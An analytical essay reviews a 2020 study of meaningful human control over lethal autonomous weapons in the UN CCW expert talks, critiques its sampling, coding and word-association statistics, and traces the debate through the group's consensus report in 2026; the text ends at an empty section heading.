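# Thea Riebe and co-authors on meaningful human control of lethal autonomous weapons

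## What the paper asked and how it was done

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have been discussing whether and how to regulate them at the United Nations in Geneva. Many of the arguments there center on meaningful human control (MHC), the demand that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) examined two weeks of those talks, one in April and one in August 2018. They asked which values relevant to MHC could be drawn from what the participants said and wrote.

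A value here is a quality that a group considers important in a weapon or its use, such as predictability or enough time to intervene. The authors expected that understanding these values and the conflicts between them more clearly would help engineers set design priorities and help diplomats regulate the weapons.

Thea Riebe, the lead author, studied peace and conflict research and is now a postdoctoral researcher at PEASEC, Christian Reuter's computer science group at TU Darmstadt in Germany. Stefka Schmid was a doctoral student in the same group. Riebe's dissertation, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), reprints the paper as one of eight studies of dual-use technology, which is technology that has both civilian and military uses, or that can do harm as well as good. The paper serves there as a case study in governance, alongside a history of US rules on encryption. The US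 government has long controlled exports of encryption, but autonomous weapons had no regulation of their own.

### The forum and its rules

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols restricting particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a new rule. In December 2016, a conference of the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS (United Nations, 2017).

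The GGE is mainly a meeting of state delegations, although its name refers to experts. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists more than 80 parties to the treaty among the participants. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and universities also took part. The agenda covered the characteristics of the weapons, the human element in the use of force, possible military applications and options for regulation. The group had to adopt its report by consensus.

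Delegations disagreed over whether the talks needed a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems first, and whether existing weapons belonged in the discussion. One borderline case is the Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships. It can strike incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner, according to the United States' working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018).

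### Where "meaningful human control" came from

MHC began as a campaigners' phrase, not a legal term. Most accounts credit Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, which started calling for it in 2013. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a paper on the idea in 2014. In 2016 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out its elements in an Article 36 briefing for CCW delegates. Riebe and her co-authors use that briefing as a starting point for their own list of values.

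International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, does not expressly mention human control. According to the United Nations report, participants in the 2018 talks pointed this out but added that the requirement could be derived from the duty to comply with IHL when using force. For example, an attacker has to distinguish civilians from fighters, and on this argument somebody must have enough control over the weapon to do so.

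Before the April session, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that seeks a ban, urged states to define lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as systems that operate without meaningful human control (MHC) in the "critical functions" of identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. Under that definition, a weapon subject to MHC would not count as a LAWS. Riebe and colleagues, however, ask how people can retain MHC of LAWS, which assumes that a weapon can be autonomous and still be subject to control.

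### Value sensitive design, first step only

The authors approach the debate through value sensitive design (VSD), a method that identifies what the people concerned value and builds it into a technology. Batya Friedman and colleagues, who developed the method, define values broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life, whether moral or not. Riebe and her co-authors narrow the definition to the standards of groups, not those of individuals.

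A full VSD project has three parts, which designers may repeat as they learn more:

- In the conceptual investigation, researchers work out who has a stake in the technology, what those people value and where their values collide.
- The empirical investigation takes researchers to the people themselves, through interviews, surveys or experiments.
- The technical investigation deals with the device: which features support the values, and how to build them.

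Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who also addressed the GGE in April 2018, applied the method in a 2006 article to the interface through which operators supervise the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile they can redirect in flight. In a conceptual investigation of such an interface, researchers would consider the lives of civilians near a target and the operator's legal duties towards them. In an empirical investigation, they would measure how well operators using the display redirect missiles under time pressure. In the technical work, they would then determine what the display shows and how much of the decision the software makes.

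Riebe, Schmid and Reuter carried out only the conceptual investigation. They did not interview delegates or operators, or build or test an interface, so their later advice on weapon design is based on reading documents. Elsewhere in her dissertation, Riebe describes a project that included all three parts. For a tool that searches Twitter for signs of cyberattacks, she and her co-authors reviewed 73 publications, surveyed 1,093 people in Germany and built a system, which they evaluated on about 150,000 tweets.

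An earlier engineering study by Canellas and Haga took existing definitions of meaningful human control as given and used them to work out which tasks to assign to people and which to machines. Riebe and colleagues object that the parties to the debate still dispute what the term means, so they began with the debate itself. They found only one previous line of work, by Ilse Verdiesen, that applied value sensitive design to lethal autonomous weapons. Verdiesen asked which moral values matter to military personnel and the public.

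It is hard to infer a government's values from diplomatic documents, because a working paper for a body that decides by consensus is partly a negotiating text. A government that often mentions reliability might not give up speed or cost savings to get it. Riebe and her co-authors partly acknowledge this when they suggest that later research complement the focus on discourse by looking at material capabilities, long-term national interests, and innovation and defence politics.

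### The 43 documents

The sample consists of 43 documents, all available online.

| Type | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| GGE working papers | 14 | 13 from governments or groups of governments, 1 from the ICRC |
| Country statements | 10 | 5 from the general debate (one by the European Union), 5 on the human element |
| Non-governmental papers | 4 | 2 from campaign groups, 2 from researchers |
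| GGE records | 3 | The 2018 report and two lists of participants |
| US documents | 4 | A Pentagon directive, two web pages of the research agency DARPA, an Army interview |
| Press items | 8 | News articles, interviews and company press releases |

A methods table in the dissertation gives the total as 42, but the categories add up to 43.

Twelve of these documents, more than a quarter, are from outside the CCW, although the research question concerns the debate in the GGE. There is fairly good reason to include the US documents, because the Pentagon directive sets the rules for autonomy in American weapons and the United States built its August working paper around it. That working paper also cites DARPA's programme on explainable AI, the subject of one of the two web pages.

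The press items are harder to justify. They include a Lockheed Martin release about a drone racing competition, a Samsung announcement about hiring AI experts, an interview with the head of the robot maker iRobot and two interviews with whistleblowers from the US drone programme. Riebe and colleagues say they wanted the positions of industry and of marginalised critics, which served as points of reference for participants in the talks, but they do not show that any delegate drew on these particular texts. Because they deliberately included actors with only an indirect part in the talks, they warn readers to treat the frequencies as indications of relationships, not as absolute figures.

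About forty governments and groups of governments spoke in the general exchange of views in April, and the sample contains five of their statements: those of Australia, Canada, the European Union, South Korea, and France and Germany jointly. Riebe and co-authors cut the number partly because the statements repeated one another and partly to reflect each actor's dominance in the discussion. Western statements were more frequent and easier to obtain, and the researchers meant their selection to mirror that imbalance.

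In a count of statements, leaving out repetitive ones makes a widely shared view look rarer than it was, while favouring dominant speakers makes their views look more common. The authors give no rule for balancing the two. The sample also already reflects a judgment about who dominated the debate, so it is weak evidence about which views were dominant. It can still show what kinds of argument speakers made and which values they tended to mention together.

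China and Russia appear only through one working paper each, although both also spoke at the meetings. The United Nations report names them among the speakers in the April exchange, and Reaching Critical Will's online archive, *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, lists both on the first day of the August session. The United States accounts for two working papers and the four additional documents. Riebe and co-authors justify this emphasis by the country's leading role in developing LAWS and in network-centric warfare, a doctrine that links dispersed forces and machines by data networks to act faster than an opponent.

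### A mix-up of the two sessions

In the table that describes their sample, Riebe and her co-authors assign seven working papers to the April meeting and seven others to the August meeting. UN records list the first seven under August and the other seven under April.

The seven papers that Riebe and co-authors place in April belong to August. They come from the United Kingdom, Estonia and Finland, France, the United States, Brazil, Australia, and Austria, Brazil and Chile jointly. Their document numbers begin with CCW/GGE.2/2018, and the header of the United States paper reads "Second Session", with the dates 27 to 31 August. The annexes to the United Nations report confirm that all seven belong to August. They also confirm that the papers numbered CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.1 to WP.7, from the Non-Aligned Movement, Argentina, Poland, the United States, the ICRC, Russia and China, belong to April.

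The mistake is easy to make because the UN renumbered the August papers as WP.8 to WP.14 of the first series in its final report, and the online list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates them to April. The error remains in the appendix to Riebe's dissertation. It does not affect the counts, because the authors pool both sessions, but it would mislead anyone who used the table to trace how positions changed between April and August.

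### How the authors coded the texts

Coding means marking passages of text with labels, called codes, so that researchers can count and compare themes. Each marked passage is one coding. Riebe and co-authors used RQDA, a free add-on to the statistics software R, and followed a form of discourse analysis inspired by the linguist Norman Fairclough. A discourse here is a shared way of talking, such as that of law or the military, that shapes what speakers treat as relevant. They took their codes partly from the documents and partly from literature on network-centric warfare.

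The codes fall into three groups. The first concerns the relationship between humans and LAWS, and covers autonomy, interaction, control, and language that gives machines human features. The authors gave a passage the MHC code only if it referred specifically to MHC, and put other mentions of control under a plain "control" code. The second group contains 23 "socio-technological values", including reliability, explainability, gender and sustainability. The third covers the wider discourses of ethics, law, economics and the military. Because RQDA offered no convenient way to test how codes relate to each other, the authors added a computer search for word stems that occur together.

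Many of the coding decisions required judgment. The United States, for example, maintained that human judgment over the use of force is distinct from human control over the weapon. A reader might code a passage calling for more judgment as control, as humans standing above machines, or as neither. According to the dissertation's statement of contributions, Schmid selected the documents, developed the codes and did the coding, while Riebe supervised the data set and the quality of the research.

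No second person coded the same texts in parallel, so there is no measure of how far two readers would have agreed. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If coders agree on 80% of passages and would agree on 50% by chance, they score 0.6. Riebe and colleagues concede that parallel coding and such a measure might have made their findings more robust. Without them, a small difference between two counts may reflect one coder's habits as much as what the delegates said.

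## What states meant by autonomy and human control

Many weapons carry out some tasks on their own and leave others to people. A guided missile may steer itself towards a target that a person chose, and a drone may fly home by itself but be unable to fire without an operator. Calling the whole weapon autonomous does not show who decides to use force. Several participants in the 2018 talks therefore treated autonomy as a property of a weapon's individual functions. Brazil said that "[a]utonomy is in and of itself a function". According to the United Nations report on the session, a semi-autonomous machine can have a great deal of autonomy in its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets), while a highly autonomous machine can have little or none in them.

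Riebe and colleagues coded 168 passages on autonomy. A third of them (56) referred specifically to selecting and targeting. Many of the others were about humans no longer being "in the loop", or the difficulty of telling degrees of autonomy apart. Some documents mentioned functions that have little to do with force, such as keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground, calculating supplies or vetting people for security clearances.

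The focus on critical functions narrowed the debate but did not settle it. The United Kingdom observed that many participants wanted human control over these functions, often naming "select and engage", but found it unclear what those words meant. Focusing on critical functions remains the usual approach, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the "standard view" and attribute to the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, among others. They point out that it also covers missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, which armed forces have had for decades. A government can therefore accept the definition without saying which weapons, if any, it wants to restrict.

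### Identifying a target and selecting it

The ICRC defines "select" as searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting a target, and "attack" as using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. Brazil repeated this definition in its working paper. Riebe and colleagues found that speakers mostly followed this usage, but they argue that detecting or identifying a target is a critical function in its own right that comes before the final selection.

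The ICRC mentioned weapons already in service that may identify targets autonomously but need a person's remote authorisation to attack. The weapon's sensors scan an area, and its software marks an object as a target if the signals match stored patterns. The weapon fires once the operator approves the attack. A human controls such a weapon if control means only making the final choice, but the operator sees only what the software has marked, and may approve an attack on a farmer if the software has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

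Other weapons leave no such gap. The United Nations report described a munition whose heat and radar sensors scan a circle 200 metres across. The warhead activates if the sensors detect a target, and otherwise it destroys itself. At the opposite extreme, the US Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar detects incoming shells and works out where they came from, but cannot attack.

The documents give only modest support for treating identification as a separate function. Riebe and co-authors concede that most of the statements on detection offer no explanation, so the distinction is largely their own reading. It is still sensible, because a later human check can miss a mistake made at this stage.

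### The six-step scale

The authors also sorted statements about the relationship between people and weapons into six codes, arranged on a scale. At one end, speakers described the machine as a being with human features, such as intelligence or the authority to decide. MHC is at the other end and implies that people have legitimate authority over the machine as an instrument. The paper gives only percentages for the codes, so the counts in the last column are those percentages multiplied by the total of 1,176 codings.

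| Step | What the wording conveys | Share | Codings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine as human-like | The weapon thinks or decides | 19.13% | 225 |
| Technology as driving force | Technical progress carries people along | 8.25% | 97 |
| Interaction | People and machines are on a roughly equal footing | 23.3% | 274 |
| Human above machine | People rank higher but may not always be in control | 24.75% | 291 |
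| Control | People control the weapon, with no mention of MHC | 21.34% | 251 |
| MHC | The speaker refers specifically to MHC | 3.23% | 38 |

Riebe and colleagues compare the codes that put humans first ("human above machine", "control" and MHC), which add up to 49%, with the two that put technology first, which add up to 27%. They conclude that most participants who took a side saw humans as superior to technology. They give the share for interaction as 27% in the text but 23.3% in the chart. The chart must be right, because the six shares add up to 100% only with the lower figure. The error does not affect their conclusion.

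The conclusion depends on the "human above machine" code, which, as the authors define it, does not always involve control. Without that code, 289 codings refer to control, meaningful or otherwise, compared with 322 on the technology side. Speakers clearly tended to rank people above machines, but they did not talk about controlling machines more often than they described them as human-like or unstoppable.

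The authors' suggestion that all 322 express support for autonomous technology is also doubtful. A campaigner who warns that robots will decide who dies is attributing a human capacity to a machine, so under the coding rules the warning could count towards the same 19% as an engineer's praise for the robot's intelligence. One of the authors' examples comes from a joint paper by Estonia and Finland about a system "capable of defining and thereby deciding the ultimate goals of its functioning". The wording in the joint paper is "would be capable", so the sentence may describe a hypothetical machine without recommending one. The same paper's demand that the talks reflect "the undeniable direction of technological development" is a better example of support.

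The figure for MHC is less ambiguous: about one in eight references to control used the term.

### Who wanted the term

Brazil and Pakistan supported meaningful human control. Brazil called it "the most promising avenue to explore". Pakistan wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to work out how much human control was necessary "to ensure that it is meaningful".

Estonia and Finland doubted that anyone could state MHC in technical terms. They added that control need not take place "contemporaneously with the delivery of force" to be meaningful. On this view, a commander who limits a weapon's area and targets before launch may have controlled it meaningfully, even if nobody can call it back. In a separate statement, Estonia called "control" and "judgment" flexible terms and denied that MHC reflected "a new or emerging norm of international law".

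The United States doubted the term's value too, noting that an operator may approve strikes by reflex. South Korea appeared to regret that delegations were exploring the scope of MHC instead of what they had to regulate. The ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots explained the term more fully than any government did.

Riebe and colleagues conclude that participants were "rather uninterested" in MHC, and that the only states to stress it were those dedicated to a ban, which they describe as potential targets of the weapons. The first conclusion fits the count, although the sample favours Western governments. The second is weaker, because they name only two states and do not break down the 38 codings by speaker. Their sample also includes a paper by Poland and a joint paper by Austria, Brazil and Chile, but they quote neither in their discussion of MHC. Austria and Poland are not obvious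 targets, so counting how often each paper used the term would have been a fair test of the claim.

Governments that avoided the term "meaningful human control" (MHC) showed little support for the concept, but they often mentioned control and the technical qualities that others use to define MHC, such as predictability and reliability. Riebe and colleagues infer that these governments had an underlying interest in keeping humans in charge. The GGE's later work can be used to check how far that interest went.

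### From 2018 to the rolling text

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led this work through a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

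The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) records that delegations had argued over what the draft's wording meant at their session that September.

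Pakistan explained the terms judgement and control at that session, and the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21) summarised its explanation in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). In its account, judgement means answering the legal questions of whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible steps to reduce it. Control is the ability to act on the answers, for example by launching an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

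In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) maintained that there could be no meaningful accountability without meaningful human control. Mexico still used the term at the final session, according to a United Nations transcript. As in 2018, mainly supporters of strict rules used it.

### "Control and human judgment"

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment". The debate appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that may contain errors in individual words.

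The change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" matters because readers will usually take "human" to cover both nouns in the first phrase, but it covers only "judgment" in the second. Pakistan objected that the new wording could suggest that a machine can control itself. It also wanted judgement to come first, because people have to judge what the law requires before they can apply control to achieve it. Norway was very sceptical of the change and argued that people must be able to apply the result of their judgement to the weapon, not just form a judgement.

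Israel supported the new word order because the old phrase could suggest that humans must control the weapon continuously. In its view, people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with IHL, and that human judgement is the critical part. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the draft went on to state that human beings exercise the control.

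States also disputed the sentence that followed. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Pakistan and Norway feared that a finding made in good faith before activation might then be enough, whatever the weapon went on to do. They preferred an Irish proposal under which people would remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon operated. Singapore replied that in air defence, missiles may arrive within seconds, too soon for a person to intervene usefully.

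Israel had the opposite objection. It feared the sentence might require a human determination for every use, and proposed dropping that requirement and keeping only compliance with the law.

The ICRC took a position between the two camps. It argued that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack. This would mean prohibiting the weapons that are hardest to control and limiting the others, for example in the types of target they may attack, the area they may cover and how long they may operate. Both camps had by now accepted Estonia and Finland's point from 2018 that control need not coincide with the use of force. Norway and Pakistan also accepted that constant direct control was unnecessary, but they disagreed with Israel and Singapore about what people must still be able to do after activating the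 weapon.

### What the group agreed

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report kept the reversed order, "control and human judgment", and the phrase does not include "meaningful".

For the first time, the group also agreed on a characterisation of LAWS. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it from paragraph 25 of the report in the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The characterisation covers weapons combined with technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

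Identifying, selecting and engaging are now separate items, matching the distinction that Riebe and colleagues drew from the 2018 documents, but a weapon must be capable of all three to fall within the characterisation. A weapon that cannot attack without remote authorisation would therefore seem to fall outside it, even if it finds its targets on its own. That might change if operators could switch off the authorisation requirement. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair said before the adoption that a system's capabilities matter, not the purpose it was designed for. He also explained that a weapon remains within the characterisation if it picks its own targets from a general class, as opposed to a specific group that the attackers have determined, such as a particular military formation.

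Critics find the result too broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", and Sari argues that the new wording could cover a loose network of sensors and computers whose components change from one attack to the next. States might then have to carry out the legal review required for new weapons on some components that are not weapons themselves. Lundgren and Wood object to the reference to loss of life. A system built only to destroy equipment can also kill, for example when debris from a target it intercepts falls on a town.

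The group reached consensus partly by deleting text. Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the June 2026 draft and found that the group had removed several safeguards. One would have prohibited the use of LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Another would have stopped a weapon from substantially changing its own targets or mission limits unless a human made or approved the change. The group also dropped a cap on the number of attacks a weapon may carry out autonomously.

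A clause requiring states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation also disappeared, and none of those four terms appears in the final report. Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. Turkey argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it, and Italy defended traceability and explainability as safeguards against unintended attacks.

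This counts against the inference that Riebe and colleagues drew from the frequent references to such qualities in 2018, since eight years later some governments would not accept them as written requirements. Part of the substance survived, however. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

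### Three readings of the same words

Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. It still regarded the text as a solid basis for negotiating a protocol, and insisted that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch similarly concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not reflect all the progress made but is enough to start negotiations.

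Russia also welcomed the report. Russia described human control as important for ensuring compliance with IHL, but said the specific forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

Just before the adoption, Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument.

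The 2026 outcome thus supports the finding that states shared an interest in control but not in the term MHC. Even governments that oppose new rules accepted that control and human judgment are needed to uphold the law. But this agreement is limited, and the 2020 paper's method would tend to overstate it. A coder using the six-step scale could code both Austria's demand that humans always remain in control and Russia's remark on the importance of human control as "control". Yet Austria wants a treaty to settle what control requires, while Russia wants each state to decide for itself.

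## The values linked to human control, and what the counts show

Riebe and colleagues also looked for the more specific qualities that speakers wanted from a weapon or its use. Their list builds on Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

### Roff and Moyes's four elements

Roff and Moyes started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. From there they arrived at four elements:

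- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** Operators can find out what the system is doing and why, and it fails gracefully when something breaks.
- **Accurate information for the user.** This covers the outcome the user wants, the way the technology works and the place where it will operate.
- **Timely human action and the potential for timely intervention.** Somebody starts the system while the information is still current, and somebody or something can step in later.
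- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Identifiable people answer for what they start or fail to stop.

Roff and Moyes let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do. No human can react within picoseconds, so they allow another system or process to intervene instead.

They also warned that good technology alone does not ensure control. Suppose a gun at a checkpoint fires at any vehicle that crosses a line, and never malfunctions. A commander who does not know that refugees are using the road still has little control over what happens there.

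Riebe and colleagues assume that engineers can build such elements into a weapon. This is plausible for reliability or a stop function, but less plausible for accountability, which depends on commanders, courts and penalties, or for knowledge of the surroundings, much of which comes from outside the weapon.

### The 23 values

Riebe and colleagues expanded the list to 23 values and counted how often each occurred in their 43 documents. They do not define each value individually, so this table uses the ordinary meanings.

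| Value | Codings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 77 | Time to decide or intervene, but also speed in battle |
| Predictability | 74 | People can foresee what the weapon will do |
| Reliability | 70 | The weapon works as intended and rarely fails |
| Productivity | 64 | It achieves more for the same money or effort |
| Accountability | 58 | Somebody answers for the outcome |
| Explainability | 53 | People can find out why the system reached a result |
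| Safety | 50 | It does not cause accidents |
| Precision | 31 | It hits the point it aims at |
| Transparency | 26 | People can see how it works |
| Intervention | 22 | People can stop or change an attack |
| Accurate information | 14 | Users get correct information when they need it |

The other twelve codes are security (32), scope (27), verification (20), trust (13), robustness (12), gender (10), sustainability (9), feasibility (8), cultural issues, suitability and prevention (7 each), and lack of transparency (2). The figure for intervention is 22 in the authors' chart but 21 in their text.

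The codes that match Roff and Moyes's elements make up 341 of the 693 codings, or 49%. The three technical qualities in the first element account for 170 of these, and accurate information accounts for 14. Speakers talked far more about how a weapon should work than about what its user needs to know, although Roff and Moyes considered both necessary.

Time's top rank in the counts is doubtful because the code covers two different meanings of time. The ICRC (2019) told the GGE that time matters for control because attackers must call off an attack, where feasible, if the target turns out not to be military or the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. To do so, they need a working link to the weapon and enough time to use it. But Riebe and colleagues also applied the code to descriptions of warfare, where time usually means acting faster than the enemy. These aims conflict, because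 a weapon that waits for an operator's decision allows more time for control but attacks more slowly.

Riebe and co-authors report that the code for time included phrases such as "in the meantime" and "at the same time". Time leads predictability by only three codings, so removing a few of these phrases could change the order. The authors also sometimes used six of the codes, including time and accountability, for remarks on procedure instead of technology.

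### Predictability and reliability

Speakers often mention reliability and predictability together, but a weapon can have one without the other. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance.

Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, attack any radar that emits a certain signal. A munition of this kind that worked 99 times out of 100 would be reliable, but its operator would not know which radar would switch on first, or whether that radar would be next to a hospital. An old artillery shell with a faulty fuse is unreliable and may fail to explode one time in five, but the gunners know roughly where it will land and what it will do if it explodes.

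The ICRC also distinguishes knowing how a system carries out its task from knowing what the outcome will be. The munition in the example may follow a simple rule that its operator understands completely, but the outcome is still uncertain because it depends on what the munition encounters. Machine learning can make the process unpredictable too. Limiting the area and duration of an attack makes the outcome easier to foresee, even if the software stays the same.

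Predictability and reliability do not settle whether a weapon is acceptable. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a weapon could be highly predictable and reliable in attacking combatants and still raise concerns about human dignity, because no person decided on each attack.

### Values for, against and neutral

Riebe and colleagues looked for passages that connect a value with human control, to find out which values support MHC. Brazil, for example, wanted people to be able to intervene and override the machine's functions where operationally possible. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, said that MHC requires enough time to deliberate on targets. France said that commanders must be able to assess a system's reliability and predictability, but the passage Riebe and colleagues quote does not mention MHC.

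The authors treat time, predictability, reliability, accountability, explainability and intervention as supporting meaningful human control. They see precision and efficiency as in tension with it. Feasibility, suitability and sustainability seem neutral to them, partly because speakers did not make clear what they meant by these words. They do not assign safety or security to any of the three groups.

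The authors found efficiency in a separate search for word stems; it is not one of their 23 codes. The closest code is productivity, the fourth most frequent, but the authors do not say which group it belongs to.

Efficiency plausibly conflicts with control, since a weapon that must wait for a human decision is slower and needs more staff. The case that precision conflicts with control is weaker, because precision does not make human control harder. The ICRC's 2018 report describes precision and reliability as the basis of the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons, which is that they might harm fewer civilians. Precision does not guarantee this, because a missile can land within a metre of its aim point and still destroy a school if the software selected the wrong building.

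Riebe and colleagues partly agree, calling the relationship between precision and control "ambiguous" and accepting that precision may be crucial for reliability and predictability. In their word search, "military" went together with "civilian" (44%), "accuracy" (34%) and "collateral" (33%), which they connect with the legal duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. This fits poorly with listing precision among the values that conflict with control.

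### What the percentages measure

For the word search, Riebe and co-authors split their documents into 230 pieces and reduced words to stems, so that "predictable" and "predictability" both become "predict". They used tm, a text-mining package for R, to find stems that tend to occur together, with a threshold of 30%. The association between predictability and reliability was 78%, and between predictability and human control it was 43%. The association between precision and efficiency was 53%.

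Such figures are very probably correlations, which measure how closely the frequencies of two words rise and fall together from one piece to the next. The authors instead present them as shares, writing, for example, that "agency" goes with 56% of all occurrences of "predict".

The package has a function for this task, findAssocs. Riebe and colleagues cite version 0.7-6 of the package but do not name the function they used. RDocumentation's *findAssocs*, for the previous version, and R Documentation's *Find Associations in a Term-Document Matrix*, for a later one, both describe the results as correlations. In *findAssocs()*, a post on the R help mailing list, rtw30606 (2012) tried the function on five short texts and got the same numbers from R's ordinary correlation function.

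The paper's results also suggest that the percentages are correlations rather than shares. Precision scores 53% with efficiency, and efficiency scores 53% with precision. A correlation is always the same in both directions, while shares usually differ.

A made-up case shows the difference. Suppose there are ten pieces of text. Stem A occurs in four of them, and stem B occurs in two of those four and nowhere else. Half of the pieces with A also contain B, and all of the pieces with B also contain A, so the shares are 50% and 100%. If no stem occurs more than once in a piece, the correlation is:

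r = (Nc − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b))

N is the number of pieces, a and b are the numbers containing A and B, and c is the number containing both. With N = 10, a = 4, b = 2 and c = 2, the result is 12 / √384, or about 0.61. In this example, 50% of the pieces containing A also contain B, and 100% of the pieces containing B also contain A, so "61%" is not the share in either case.

Rare words can score high by chance. If one stem occurs in ten of 230 pieces and another occurs in only one of those ten, their correlation is about 0.31, so a single shared piece is enough to pass the 30% threshold. If both stems occur only once, in the same piece, the correlation is 1. *findAssocs* (2021) gives sample output for a set of news texts in which "oil" correlates at 0.87 with the number "15.8" and at 0.80 with "clearly", "who" and "winter".

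Something similar may have happened with precision, which scores exactly 48% with "Afghanistan", "Libya" and "cruel". One would expect identical scores if all three words came from the same one or two pieces. The result would then reflect one text about past wars rather than a pattern in how delegates talk about precision.

The link between predictability and reliability is better supported, because speakers used both words often. It is also unsurprising, since Roff and Moyes had already noted that people tend to pair the two. A stock phrase repeated in many documents produces a high correlation even if no speaker argues that the two are connected.

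Even a solid correlation does not show that a speaker supports a value, or that one value causes another. A delegate who demands predictability and human control uses the same word stems as one who rejects both. Italy and Russia took opposite sides on traceability and explainability in 2026, but a word search would record the same association for each.

The method is also poorly suited to finding conflicts between values. The function's threshold runs from zero to one, so it lists only positive correlations and leaves out words that speakers avoid using together, which would correlate negatively. Riebe and colleagues note that efficiency does not appear alongside control, ethics or humanitarian law, but they would see the same result if speakers simply discussed these subjects in different places. The passages themselves would be better evidence of a conflict, for instance if a government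 argued that waiting for an operator's approval makes a weapon too slow.

### Ethics, law and the military

Among the wider discourses, ethics had 395 codings, international law 349, the military's operating structure (such as command and subordination) 249, economics 167, and network-centric warfare 164. Riebe and co-authors conclude that ethical vocabulary is a dominant frame for the discussion and that the principles of international humanitarian law remain a dominant reference point.

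Ethics may lead because of how Riebe and her co-authors grouped their codes. They placed the principles of humanitarian law, with 205 codings, under ethics, although these principles are law. If the ethics total of 395 includes them, moving them to law would leave ethics with 190 codings and law with 554.

The military discourse looks smaller than it is because Riebe and co-authors split it into four codes. Besides operating structure and network-centric warfare, these are warfare in general (175) and military advantage (149). Together they have 737 codings, almost as many as the 744 for ethics and international law. The sums are rough, since one passage can carry several codes, but they do not indicate that ethics and law clearly outweighed military thinking.

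The twelve documents from outside the CCW may also have affected these counts. The company press releases and the pages of the Pentagon's research agency likely raised the figures for economics, productivity and network-centric warfare. The interviews with drone whistleblowers probably raised the count for ethics, and perhaps the counts for words about past wars that appear next to "precision". Riebe and co-authors point out that the GGE documents were considerably longer, which limits the effect, but they do not give separate counts. Counting the other 31 documents on their own would show how much the result depends on these twelve.

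Some of the codes came from literature on network-centric warfare, so Riebe and co-authors were looking for this doctrine from the start. A code that gathers all phrases related to the doctrine will catch many speakers who never named it.

### Asking experts directly

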